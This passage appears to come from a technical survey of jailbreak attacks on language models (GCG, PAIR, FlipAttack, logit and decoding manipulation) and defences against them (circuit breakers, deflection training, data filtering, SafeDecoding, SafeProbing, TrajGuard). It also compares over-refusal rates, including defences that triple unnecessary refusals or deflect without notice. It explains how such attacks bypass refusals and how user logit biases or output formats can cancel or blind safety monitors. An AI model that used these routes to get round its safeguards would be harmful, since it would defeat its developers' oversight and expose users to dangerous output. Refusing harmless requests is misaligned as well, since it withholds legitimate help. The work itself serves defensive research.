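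The training has to trigger harmful processing, but a model that sees a harmful request may just refuse. The researchers therefore removed the request from many training examples and kept only the harmful answer. The model should then react to harmful text in its answer regardless of how the text got there. In one example with a prefilled harmful answer, the vectors began to change while the model was still reading the prefill. After such a change, the retrained model may refuse or produce nonsense.

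The table shows the researchers' own HarmBench results, in percent. The input embedding attack adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, so it isn't limited to prompts that someone could type.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefill | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
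| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |

The training also reduced harmful tool calls by more than 80% when the interface forced the model to begin with the name of a tool. But when the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted requests in that category best, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well to others.

Scores on standard ability tests changed by less than 1%. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, increased more. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Zou and colleagues call the loss of capability minimal, which is true of the test scores, but a Llama 3 user would get almost three times as many unnecessary refusals.

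### How circuit breakers fared in later tests

Developers of a defence may not find the strongest attack on it. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the input embedding attack and raised its success rate from under 16% in the original tests to 100%. Schwinn cautions that this result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, but it matters for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can alter embeddings.

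Wang, Hu and Wagner tested attacks on decoding. The table compares Harmful Info Scores on AdvBench for the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model and a version with circuit breakers.

| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| LINT | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| JULI, limited access | 2.21 | 0.75 |
| JULI, full access | 3.44 | 2.35 |
| Emulated disalignment | 3.02 | 3.36 |

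With circuit breakers, weak-to-strong jailbreaking did no better than no attack, and LINT and the limited form of JULI produced much less informative answers. Circuit breakers protected against JULI better than recovery training did, although the base models differ. Blocking a refusal doesn't help an attacker much if the model's other likely tokens no longer lead to a useful answer.

JULI with full access kept about two thirds of its score, so the defence hadn't erased the knowledge. With limited access, JULI gets only five log probabilities and lacks the model's last layer, which the full version builds into its network. The test doesn't show which of these two restrictions mattered more.

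The choice of judge matters even more with circuit breakers, because they can make the model produce nonsense. The public scoring model gave FlipAttack 4.76 on the defended model, the highest score of any attack, while the Harmful Info Score was only 0.50. Without any attack, the public scoring model rated the defended model's answers at 3.07 and the ordinary model's at 1.64, so by that measure the defence would appear to have made the model more dangerous.

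Emulated disalignment succeeded because the answers come from the base version, and the defended model supplies only the denominator of the formula. Suppose the base version gives "flour" a probability of 0.6 and "sugar" 0.4, and a circuit breaker has scrambled the defended model so badly that it gives both tokens 0.01. With α at 1, the attack squares the base version's probabilities and the equal denominators cancel. After normalization, "flour" has 0.69 and "sugar" 0.31, a stronger preference for "flour" than the base version had.

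Wang, Hu and Wagner write that access to an unaligned base version is often impractical. That is true of hosted models, but Meta published the base version of Llama 3 along with the chat version. A developer who publishes both but hardens only the chat version releases the same knowledge without the defence. Withholding the base version would close this route for new knowledge, but researchers and companies that build their own models from base versions could no longer use it.

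### Giving a harmless answer when refusal is impossible

Strategic Deflection, the defence by Rachidy and colleagues, assumes that an attacker can block every refusal, so it trains the model to answer a related harmless question instead. For example, when asked for help robbing a museum, the model explains how museums protect their collections.

The researchers started from the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a harmless question on the same topic. They combined each request with 34 affirmative openings. Mistral 7B then continued every opening twice, once with an answer to the harmless question and once with an answer to the original request. This produced 3,400 pairs, of which 2,890 went into training. With y⁺ for the harmless answer and y⁻ for the harmful one, the loss is

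L = −log σ( β · log p(y⁺ | x) − β · log p(y⁻ | x) ) − λ · log p(y⁺ | x),

where σ is the same function as in CodeShield's loss, and β and λ are fixed weights. The first part rewards the model for preferring the harmless answer, and the second makes that answer more likely in itself.

Both answers begin with the same opening a, so its probability cancels in the first part:

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) = log p(rest of y⁺ | x, a) − log p(rest of y⁻ | x, a).

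The comparison therefore covers only what the model writes after it has seemed to agree, the situation a forced opening creates. CodeShield applies the same principle to programs with its harmless code.

The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Attack | Original | Recovery training | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
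| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | LogitsTrap | 92.6 | 59.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 6.2 | – | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LogitsTrap | 89.3 | – | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 36.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | LogitsTrap | 94.7 | – | 13.1 |

Deflection did better than recovery training on the one model where the researchers compared them. An attacker can list the words that typically appear in refusals and suppress them. A deflection, such as a harmless answer about museums, uses much the same vocabulary as a harmful answer, so the attacker has no obvious list of words to suppress.

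The training method made a large difference. When the researchers used direct preference optimization on Llama 3.2 3B with the same data, LogitsTrap still succeeded 72.6% of the time, although the training curves looked equally good. This is possibly because the method only compares the two answers, so it can widen the gap between them while making both less likely. The second part of the loss above prevents that. This weakness can't be the whole explanation, since CodeShield worked well with direct preference optimization.

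The only manipulation in these tests is LogitsTrap, which Rachidy and colleagues devised themselves. LINT would be a harder test, because it rejects off-topic replies, such as a remark about a balanced diet in answer to a question about baking, and should reject deflections too. JULI's network could also learn to favour harmful continuations over harmless ones if both remain among the candidates.

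Scores on four short tests of general ability changed by between −0.02 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test has 100 questions, too few to rule out small losses. The tests were also a poor check for unwanted deflection, which would be most likely on harmless questions about sensitive topics.

### Whether deflection misleads users

Someone who suppresses a model's refusals has little claim to be told when an answer avoids the question, but deflection can also mislead people who haven't attacked the model. Their request may look harmful when it isn't, as when a museum guard asks how thieves get in. After a refusal, the guard knows to rephrase or look elsewhere, whereas a deflection begins with "Sure" and answers a different question.

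After the training, the models still refused most direct requests. The share of answers to AdvBench requests that contained refusal language fell from 99.6% to 98.0% for Llama 2, from 93.3% to 92.1% for Mistral, and from 95.8% to 85.6% for Llama 3.2. At least 14% of the Llama 3.2 answers therefore contained neither refusal language nor, according to the judge, anything harmful. Many of these were probably deflections, even though no attack was used. The loss may encourage deflection because its second part makes whole answers more likely, including their affirmative openings. CodeShield avoids this problem by also training the model to prefer a refusal over harmless code.

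These refusal rates are approximate. The original Mistral model gave harmful answers to 36.2% of the requests, yet 93.3% of its answers contained a refusal word, so at least 29% of its answers were harmful and also contained a refusal word. The word list includes "legal" and "responsible", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

Deflection can also go wrong if the model answers the original question with false information. A confident false answer to a medical question, for example, could hurt someone who trusted it. The training examples don't teach the model to give false answers, since they answer a different question, and scores on TruthfulQA rose slightly for all three models. But the judge was told to count a wrong answer as safe if it contained no harmful content, so the success rates wouldn't reveal false answers.

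To avoid misleading the user, a model that deflects could say that it is answering a different question. This works in ordinary use, but LogitsTrap suppresses words the model would need, such as "instead" and "cannot", so it can't give this notice during the attack. Deflection is easier to justify as a last resort, after the attacker has removed every way to refuse, than as a normal response. A developer who adopts it should at least check that the model still refuses openly when its logits are not being manipulated.

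### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

All these methods leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop the model from revealing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. They first used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the simpler version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In another version, they used a small classifier to review the documents flagged for the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

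The researchers measured knowledge with questions on biology related to such threats but not dangerous in itself. Many multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, where chance would give 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model was given only the question, and a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test.

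This second result is relevant to logit manipulation because the program read the model's probabilities without asking it to write anything, so a refusal couldn't have hidden the knowledge. If the right answer is no more probable than the wrong ones, an attacker who reads or reweights the scores can't use them to pick it out. Because the filtering happens in pre-training, it also protects the base version of the model, which the emulated disalignment attack exploits.

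That conclusion is an inference from the knowledge tests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models through prompts, internal values and further training, not by changing the decoder. Their training attack is arguably harder to resist than a changed decoder, since it can add knowledge that no decoding rule could supply. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas attackers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. Even training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly weakened circuit breakers, but it left the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions unchanged.

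Filtering doesn't help if the attacker provides the missing information. The filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt contained a relevant passage. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which had held up well under changed sampling. Filtering and circuit breakers therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, an attacker might likewise use a small unsafe model that has the knowledge to supply some of it to a filtered large model, but may then not need the large one.

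The researchers also tried adding false documents about the topic to the training data. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often increased the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect the documents drew the models' attention to biology and helped them guess.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities after filtering. Legitimate users lose the filtered knowledge too, and for hosted models the researchers suggest giving trusted users access to that knowledge through a separate database. The models they tested were small and had no chat training, so the results don't establish how well filtering works at the scale of leading models. By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well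 it worked.

Filtering suits harms that depend on specialized knowledge. Writing a fraudulent email or a harassing message requires little more than ordinary language and an understanding of people, which no developer could remove from a useful model. For such requests, developers of open-weight models still have to rely on training that changes how the model uses its knowledge.

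## Defences that act while the answer is being generated

Whoever runs the decoder can defend a model without retraining it, either by shifting the scores towards a refusal or by monitoring the answer and stopping it if necessary. Shifting the scores uses much the same arithmetic as the attacks, but for the opposite purpose. Both approaches can protect a hosted model, including an open-weight model that a company runs for its customers, but like a provider's other safeguards, they don't work on a model that the attacker runs.

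### Combining a model with a more cautious copy

SafeDecoding, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe its steps:

1. The defender trains a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests more firmly. This copy serves as the expert.
2. At each position, the model and the expert both rank the possible next tokens. The decoder takes the top k tokens from each ranking, with k just large enough for the two lists to share at least c tokens, and drops all the tokens they don't share.
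3. The decoder gives each shared token v the score F(v) = p(v) + α · [ p_expert(v) − p(v) ] and turns the scores into probabilities.

After the first two tokens, the original model writes the rest alone, which saves computation and preserves the quality of the text.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt makes the original model assign probabilities of 0.70 to "Sure", 0.20 to "The" and 0.10 to "I", while the expert assigns them 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. If c is 2, the decoder must take the top three tokens from each ranking to find two in common, so it keeps all three. With α at 0.8, "I" rises to 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74, and "Sure" drops to 0.16. If c were 1, the top two tokens from each ranking would be enough, because both pairs include "The". The decoder would then have to pick "The", although neither model ranks it first. In a full vocabulary, the same rule can exclude a refusal token that the original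 model ranks low.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna 7B, a weakly aligned model from 2023, with 50 prompts per attack. GCG's success rate fell from 86% to 0%. PAIR, which uses another language model to keep rewriting the request, had its success rate fall from 80% to 4%. Decoding took only 2% to 7% longer on the three models they timed. But prefills worked about as well with SafeDecoding as without it. The expert had learned to refuse at the start of an answer, and a prefill takes the answer past that point.

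Later tests on other models were much less favourable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven prompt-based jailbreaks in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. SafeDecoding lowered their average success rate only from 69.0% to 67.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 87.7% to 80.7% on Mistral 7B. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 304 jailbreak prompts from five attacks in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. With SafeDecoding, the number of prompts that worked fell from 34 to 0 on Llama 2 7B, stayed at 183 on Mistral 7B and rose from 237 to 254 on Gemma 7B. The quality of the expert may explain the difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had to train their own experts with SafeDecoding's scripts because its developers had not published any for Qwen or Mistral.

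Estimates of over-refusal vary even more. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. False refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the answers, but from 26.8% to 65.6% when a program searched for refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues, who also used keywords, counted 223 refusals on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, up from none. That is hard to reconcile with Wang, Zhu and Cheng's finding that the model's GSM8K score fell only from 15.9% to 14.6%. Many of the supposed refusals were probably answers that began with a cautious phrase.

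### Drafting with a small, safer model

An expert as large as the model itself is expensive to train. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding uses a much smaller expert, which in most tests is TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained it with Qi and colleagues' recovery training so that it can return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The small model must have the same vocabulary as the large one.

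The small model also speeds up decoding through speculative sampling. It drafts three tokens, and the large model computes probabilities for all three positions in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. The decoder combines the two models' probabilities and keeps the draft up to the first token that doesn't fit the combined probabilities.

Rejected drafts serve as a warning. On ordinary requests, the two models mostly agree. Under a jailbreak, the large model tends to comply while the small one refuses, so the decoder rejects more drafts. For each block of seven tokens, it computes a match ratio:

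β = (drafted tokens accepted) / 7.

The threshold starts at 0.6, so five accepted tokens (0.71) pass and four (0.57) do not. The ratio determines how the decoder treats the next block:

- If the ratio is high, the decoder chooses among tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small model little weight, with α at 0.3 for Llama 2. When none of the large model's favourite tokens is in the shared set, it relies on the large model alone.
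- If the ratio is low, it chooses among the top ten tokens of either model and raises α to 0.8. A refusal token that the large model ranks low can then still win.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has these two cases the wrong way round, presumably by mistake.

The table shows how often prefills of 10 and 40 tokens led to harmful answers, in percent. The test set was HEx-PHI.

| Model | Prefill | No defence | SafeDecoding | Recovery training | Speculative method |
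|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 tokens | 33.0 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 tokens | 34.6 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 10 tokens | 68.2 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 10.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 40 tokens | 65.8 | 65.2 | 25.5 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 tokens | 46.7 | – | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 tokens | 50.2 | – | 2.4 | 4.7 |

A small model that has learned to recover can pass most of that ability on to a larger one without changing the larger model's weights. On Vicuna, this worked better than training the large model directly. SafeDecoding was still stronger against prompt-based jailbreaks on Vicuna, where PAIR succeeded 4% of the time and GCG 0%, compared with 18% and 10% against the speculative method.

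The method added few false refusals on XSTest, where the rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 20.0% to 20.8%. The small model's weakness hurt mathematics more, with GSM8K scores falling from 32.3% to 26.5% on Llama 2 13B and from 81.8% to 75.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. That is a noticeable loss, even if the researchers call the model's usefulness largely intact. Recovery training did far worse in the same comparison, scoring 10.3% on Llama 3.1. Qi and colleagues had reported only a slight loss of usefulness from that training, so the settings used here may not have suited the model.

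Time per token fell by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama 2 7B and 29% on Llama 2 13B compared with ordinary decoding. Speculative sampling without a safety step would also save time, so the safety step itself may still add some.

### Subtracting the scores from an unsafe prompt

A provider can do without a second model by comparing one model's scores under two system prompts. The contrastive logit steering of Ratnakar and Vats becomes a defence when its strength is negative. With λ as a positive number, the formula is then

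z̃ = z_neutral − λ · (z_unrestricted − z_restrictive).

The subtraction lowers the logits of tokens that an instruction to ignore all restrictions would make more likely. Suppose "I" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" a logit of 6 under a jailbreak prompt. Their logits are 2 and 7 under the unrestricted prompt, and 8 and 3 under the restrictive prompt. With λ at 0.5, the defence adds half of the restrictive logit minus the unrestricted logit, so "I" rises to 5 + 3 = 8 and "Sure" drops to 6 − 2 = 4. If only these two tokens are considered, the probability of "I" rises from 0.27 to 0.98.

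This method triples the computation. It may also change the scores for harmless requests, because an instruction to refuse makes a model more cautious in general, and a high λ could then cause false refusals. The protection also weakens if a jailbreak prompt overrides both system prompts, because the difference between the scores they produce shrinks.

### Judging a request by the first token's probabilities

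Some defences leave the scores unchanged and only block or allow the answer. Lee and colleagues' method, LADE, does this before the model writes anything. It uses the probabilities of the possible first tokens, including those ranked below the top one. Using the first token fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

LADE first computes each token's average first-position probability over 253 harmful requests, μ_h(v), and over a set of harmless ones, μ_b(v). It then keeps the 500 tokens with the largest difference

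Δ(v) = | μ_h(v) − μ_b(v) |.

LADE rescales the probabilities of these tokens to add up to one and uses them as the coordinates of a point representing the request. It blocks a new request if its average distance to the five nearest known harmful requests is below a threshold. In the three-token example, a known harmful request might give "I", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A new request with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would be about 0.13 away from it, and one with 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 would be about 1.05 away.

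The researchers chose the tokens using Llama 3 8B, matched them to the vocabularies of five other models, and applied them to those models. With each of the six models as the source in turn, average accuracy across the pairs was 97%. It was 92% when LADE read the second token instead of the first, and 84% when it read the third. On Gemma 7B, accuracy was 68% for the base version and 94% for the chat version, so a large part of the signal comes from training after the base stage.

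LADE's reported results seem to count the filter's decisions rather than the answers a user would receive. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded 5 times without a defence and 11 times with LADE, although a filter that only blocks requests can't make a model comply more often. The 11 were probably prompts that passed the filter, some of which the model would then have refused. The baseline for direct requests also looks doubtful, because it shows Llama 3 8B complying with 316 of 520 AdvBench requests, whereas Li and colleagues found harmful answers to only 1% of them when they tested JailMine.

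### Probing the model for a warning

Zhao, Wang and colleagues noticed that a jailbroken model sometimes ends a harmful answer with a warning about it. Their method, SafeProbing, checks throughout the answer whether the model is ready to give such a warning. At a random 20% of positions, it takes a copy of the answer so far, adds "Note that this is", and measures how strongly the model expects "illegal and unethical" to follow:

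L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(dᵢ | request, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁).

Here d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low L means the model assigns these words a high probability. If L falls below 2, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.14 per token, the decoder stops and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it continues the answer without the added words.

In one harmful answer, L was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.07 in the middle of the instructions and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about prevention, so a single check at the end would have missed the harmful content. Under AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated prompt attack, 26.7% of Qwen 2.5's answers were safe without a defence, 28.8% with a single check at the end and 93.1% with checks at 5% of positions. On Mistral, the check at the end alone raised the share of safe answers from 15.2% to 86.9%.

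To sharpen the signal, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 1,000 examples. The original still writes the answer, and the copy does the probing. Training first converts the loss into a number between 0 and 1:

f(L) = 2 / (1 + exp(β · L)).

In training, L covers the whole warning, including "Note that this is". With β at 0.5, f is 1 when L is 0 and 0.15 when L is 5. Training moves f towards 1 after harmful answers and towards 0 after harmless ones. It helped less than one might expect, because the untrained model already provided most of the signal. Over three attacks on Qwen, the average success rate was 9.7% when the untrained model did the probing and 6.9% when the trained copy did. On Mistral, the rates were 12.6% and 2.2%.

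The threshold depends on the exact words. Across one set of attacks, L averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". Harmful content that is legal might not trigger the warning. SafeProbing was also less effective against DRA, a prompt attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. On Qwen3 8B, DRA still succeeded on 31% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, down from 92%.

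### Following the model's internal state

TrajGuard, presented by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitors the values that a model computes internally as it writes. The researchers collected these values for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions at eight layers of the model. At each new token, TrajGuard measures how far the current state is from each group and takes the difference:

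r = d(harmless) − d(harmful).

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the group varies widely. A positive r means the state is closer to the harmful group. Jailbreak prompts often look harmless by this measure, but the state tends to drift towards the harmful group once the model starts writing the actual content.

Single tokens can be misleading, so TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens and over the layers, and then updates a running score:

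p(t) = 0.8 · p(t − 1) + 0.2 · (averaged r).

If the averaged r stayed at 2 and the threshold were 1, the score would rise from 0 to 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18 over the first four tokens. TrajGuard pauses the answer once the score has been above the threshold for three consecutive tokens, which here happens at the sixth token. A judge, by default the same model with a special prompt, then checks whether the request and the partial answer are safe. TrajGuard ends the answer if the verdict is unsafe and otherwise resets the score to zero.

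Without the judge, false positives on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full method. The judge was also tested alone, reading the answer every 40 tokens, as a simple streaming output classifier, which checks text as it appears. It produced no more false positives than the full method, but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. Monitoring the internal state therefore mainly saves time, because the full method calls the judge only when there is some reason for suspicion.

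TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but took about 86 tokens for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes. A service that displays text as it is generated would already have shown those tokens. To avoid this, the provider has to hold back the beginning of every answer.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over each paper's prompt-based jailbreaks. The attacks and judges differ between papers, so the table does not rank the defences. For LADE, the last column shows the share of prompts that apparently passed the filter.

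| Defence | Model | Attacks | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | Qwen3 8B | 5 | 29 | 10 |
| LADE | Mistral 7B | 5 | 60 | 4 |
| LADE | Gemma 7B | 5 | 78 | 26 |
| SafeProbing | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 69 | 5 |
| SafeProbing | Mistral 7B | 7 | 88 | 2 |
| TrajGuard | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 57 | 4 |
| TrajGuard | Mistral 7B | 12 | 75 | 10 |

TrajGuard had a small advantage over Qwen3Guard, a classifier that read only the prompts in this test. Qwen3Guard reduced the average attack success rate to 8% on Llama 3.1 and 9% on Mistral. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the highest harm rating, so these rates exclude less severe answers.

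Over-refusal was mostly low. SafeProbing blocked 18 of about 250 harmless XSTest prompts with Qwen and 11 with Mistral. TrajGuard raised over-refusal on the same test by 1.5 percentage points with Vicuna. LADE blocked 6 of 1,500 ordinary questions with Llama 2, but 95 with Mistral.

LADE is the fastest, at 34 milliseconds per request, because it uses the first token's probabilities, which the model has to compute anyway. TrajGuard adds about 5 milliseconds per token. SafeProbing makes answers take 48% longer when it checks 20% of positions. Checking 5% of positions worked nearly as well and makes answers take 12% longer.

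### What to expect under logit manipulation

None of these results comes from a test in which the attacker changed the scores. The tests of SafeDecoding and the speculative method used prompts and prefills, while those of SafeProbing and TrajGuard used only prompts. Lee and colleagues also used only prompts in their main experiments, but included prefills in a supplementary test. The defences' performance against logit manipulation therefore has to be inferred from how they work.

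LADE's task may be easier against logit manipulation than in its own tests, because the attacker can leave the request in plain words. LADE recognized 96% of the plain AdvBench requests on Llama 3 8B. Plain wording is no longer available to LADE if the attacker hides the request in an output format, as in the concealed Constrained Decoding Attack.

SafeProbing and TrajGuard examine the answer itself, so they could in principle detect harmful text however the attacker obtained it. SafeProbing seems likely to be the more reliable of the two. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a much clearer internal signal of harm at inserted markers than at ordinary tokens. SafeProbing's added phrase may work like such a marker, whereas TrajGuard has to combine signals from many ordinary tokens.

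Attacks such as JULI request one token at a time and send back the growing answer, so each call looks like a new answer of one token. The speculative method would never complete a block of seven, and TrajGuard would never register three tokens in a row above its threshold. To prevent this, the provider must also run the monitor over the text the user supplies. SafeDecoding, however, would treat every token as the first of an answer and intervene each time, though its expert does little after a harmful opening.

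### The order of safety and user-supplied steps

Many services let users adjust decoding by setting a logit bias or an output format. If the provider also changes the logits for safety, the result depends on which change comes first.

In the SafeDecoding example, combining the model and the expert gives "I" a probability of 0.74. Suppose the user has set a logit bias of 4 on "Sure". The table shows the probabilities for each point at which the decoder could apply the bias.

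| Where the bias applies | "I" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| After the safety step | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Before it, to both models | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Before it, to the original model only | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

A logit bias applied after the defence cancels it. If the bias is applied earlier but also affects the expert, "Sure" is still the most likely token. The model still refuses only if the user can't change the expert's probabilities. Then even an unlimited bias couldn't raise the probability of "Sure" above 0.22, because the original model contributes only a fifth of the mixture when α is 0.8.

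Contrastive steering doesn't have this protection. A bias b on "Sure" under all three system prompts cancels in the difference but remains in the neutral term:

(z_neutral + b) − λ · [ (z_unrestricted + b) − (z_restrictive + b) ] = z̃ + b.

The bias has the same effect as if the decoder had added it after the safety step. The provider would have to limit its size or refuse it.

Output formats are harder to reconcile with safety. If the format constraint runs last and blocks "I", the decoder can only select "Sure" or "The", regardless of how the safety step ranked the tokens. If the safety step runs last and can restore blocked tokens, the refusal returns, but the output may no longer fit the format. A provider therefore can't guarantee a valid format and also allow refusals in words the format excludes.

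Defences that stop the answer avoid this conflict because they don't need a refusal token. The service can end the request and return an error outside the required format. But the user's settings must not affect the monitor. If a bias against the word "illegal" also applied to SafeProbing's hidden check, L would rise and harmful text could pass. A format that allowed only "SAFE" would force TrajGuard's judge to return that verdict. The provider must therefore compute the monitor's scores from the unmodified logits and run the judge as a separate request without the user's settings.

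## How these attacks compare with prompt-based jailbreaks in access, stealth and cost

Anyone who can send text to a model can try a prompt-based jailbreak. Logit manipulation also requires control of at least one setting that affects decoding, and often access to the logits themselves. It might be harder to detect, because the prompt contains no strange text, and cheaper to repeat, because it needs no search for a prompt. Both advantages depend on where the model runs and which costs one counts.

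### Three prompt-based jailbreaks

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of tokens to the request and adjusts it until the model is likely to agree. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, minimize

L = −log p(affirmative opening | request, added string).

At each step, GCG uses gradients to identify replacement tokens that should lower L, tests a random selection of them and keeps the best. GCG has the same aim as a forced opening but works by changing the input. In the three-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.05, so L is 3.07. Adding 4 to the logit of "Sure" immediately lowers L to 0.32, whereas GCG has to find input text that makes the model itself produce this change.

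Text added to a prompt can distort the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues point out that a string telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely, so they aim for a response that opens by repeating the request. Most logit manipulation attacks avoid this problem because they leave the request unchanged.

PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, for example as a role-play or an appeal to authority. The target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the rewriting model uses the result to try again. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), PAIR ran 30 conversations per request with up to three rewrites of the request in each, so it called the target at most 90 times.

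The number of attempts seems to matter more than this exchange, which Chao and colleagues consider critical. In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared the standard setup with one that used all 90 calls for first versions, without any feedback. The success rate on GPT-3.5 fell only from 98.8% to 92.7%. They also note that a rewritten request is not guaranteed to keep its original meaning.

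FlipAttack disguises the request with a fixed rule, such as reversing its letters, and asks the model to restore and answer it. "How do I bake bread?" would become "?daerb ekab I od woH". The attack works only if the model can read the disguised text, and the extra task can make the answer worse. In tests by Wang, Hu and Wagner, the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B model had a Harmful Info Score of 0.79 out of 5 under FlipAttack, compared with 2.14 when asked plainly.

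### Access, preparation and transfer

The table compares these methods with the main logit manipulation attacks. The times in seconds are for Llama 3 8B on the attacker's own hardware. The traces are visible only if someone other than the attacker runs the model.

| Attack | Access | Preparation | Cost per request | Transfer to other models | Visible traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights, for the search | None, or hours for a reusable string | 937 seconds for a new search | Varies widely | Gibberish in the prompt |
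| PAIR | Text | None | Up to 90 calls | Varies widely | Many versions of one request |
| FlipAttack | Text | None | One call | Same rule, uneven results | Reversed text |
| Looser sampling | Sampling settings | None | About ten answers | Same method, uneven results | Plain request, repeated |
| LINT | Hundreds of scores per position, control of the next token | None | 99.7 seconds | Needs no retraining | Plain request, answer sent back in parts |
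| Weak-to-strong | All probabilities | Small unsafe model | 1.39 seconds | Models with the same vocabulary | Plain request |
| JULI | Five log probabilities, prefill | Small network | 0.71 seconds, or one call per token | Weak, even within a family | Plain request, answer growing by a token per call |
| BLINDBIAS | Text, prefill | Small network | 283 calls on Gemini 3.5 Flash | New network for each target | As for JULI, with many repeated calls |
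| Grammar attacks | Output format | None, or a format for each request | One call | Same method worked on many models | Plain request, or a harmful format |

Grammar attacks need only slightly more access than prompt-based ones, because many services let any developer specify an output format. The other logit manipulation attacks need features that several providers have removed from their newest models.

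A successful prompt-based attack produces text that other people can paste into other models. Zou, Wang and colleagues optimized strings on small open-weight models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. When Chao and colleagues later moved GCG strings from Vicuna to other models, 57% worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on a newer version of GPT-4 and none on two versions of Claude. Of PAIR's prompts for Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4 and almost none on Claude. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the rates are outdated, but they show that transfer depended heavily on the target model.

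Results on current models are just as uneven. Wang, Li and colleagues tested FlipAttack on AdvBench and graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5. The attack averaged 4.11 on GLM-5 but only 1.44 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 3.13 in the JULI tests. Google may have trained its newer model to recognize such disguises, although different judges graded the two sets of answers.

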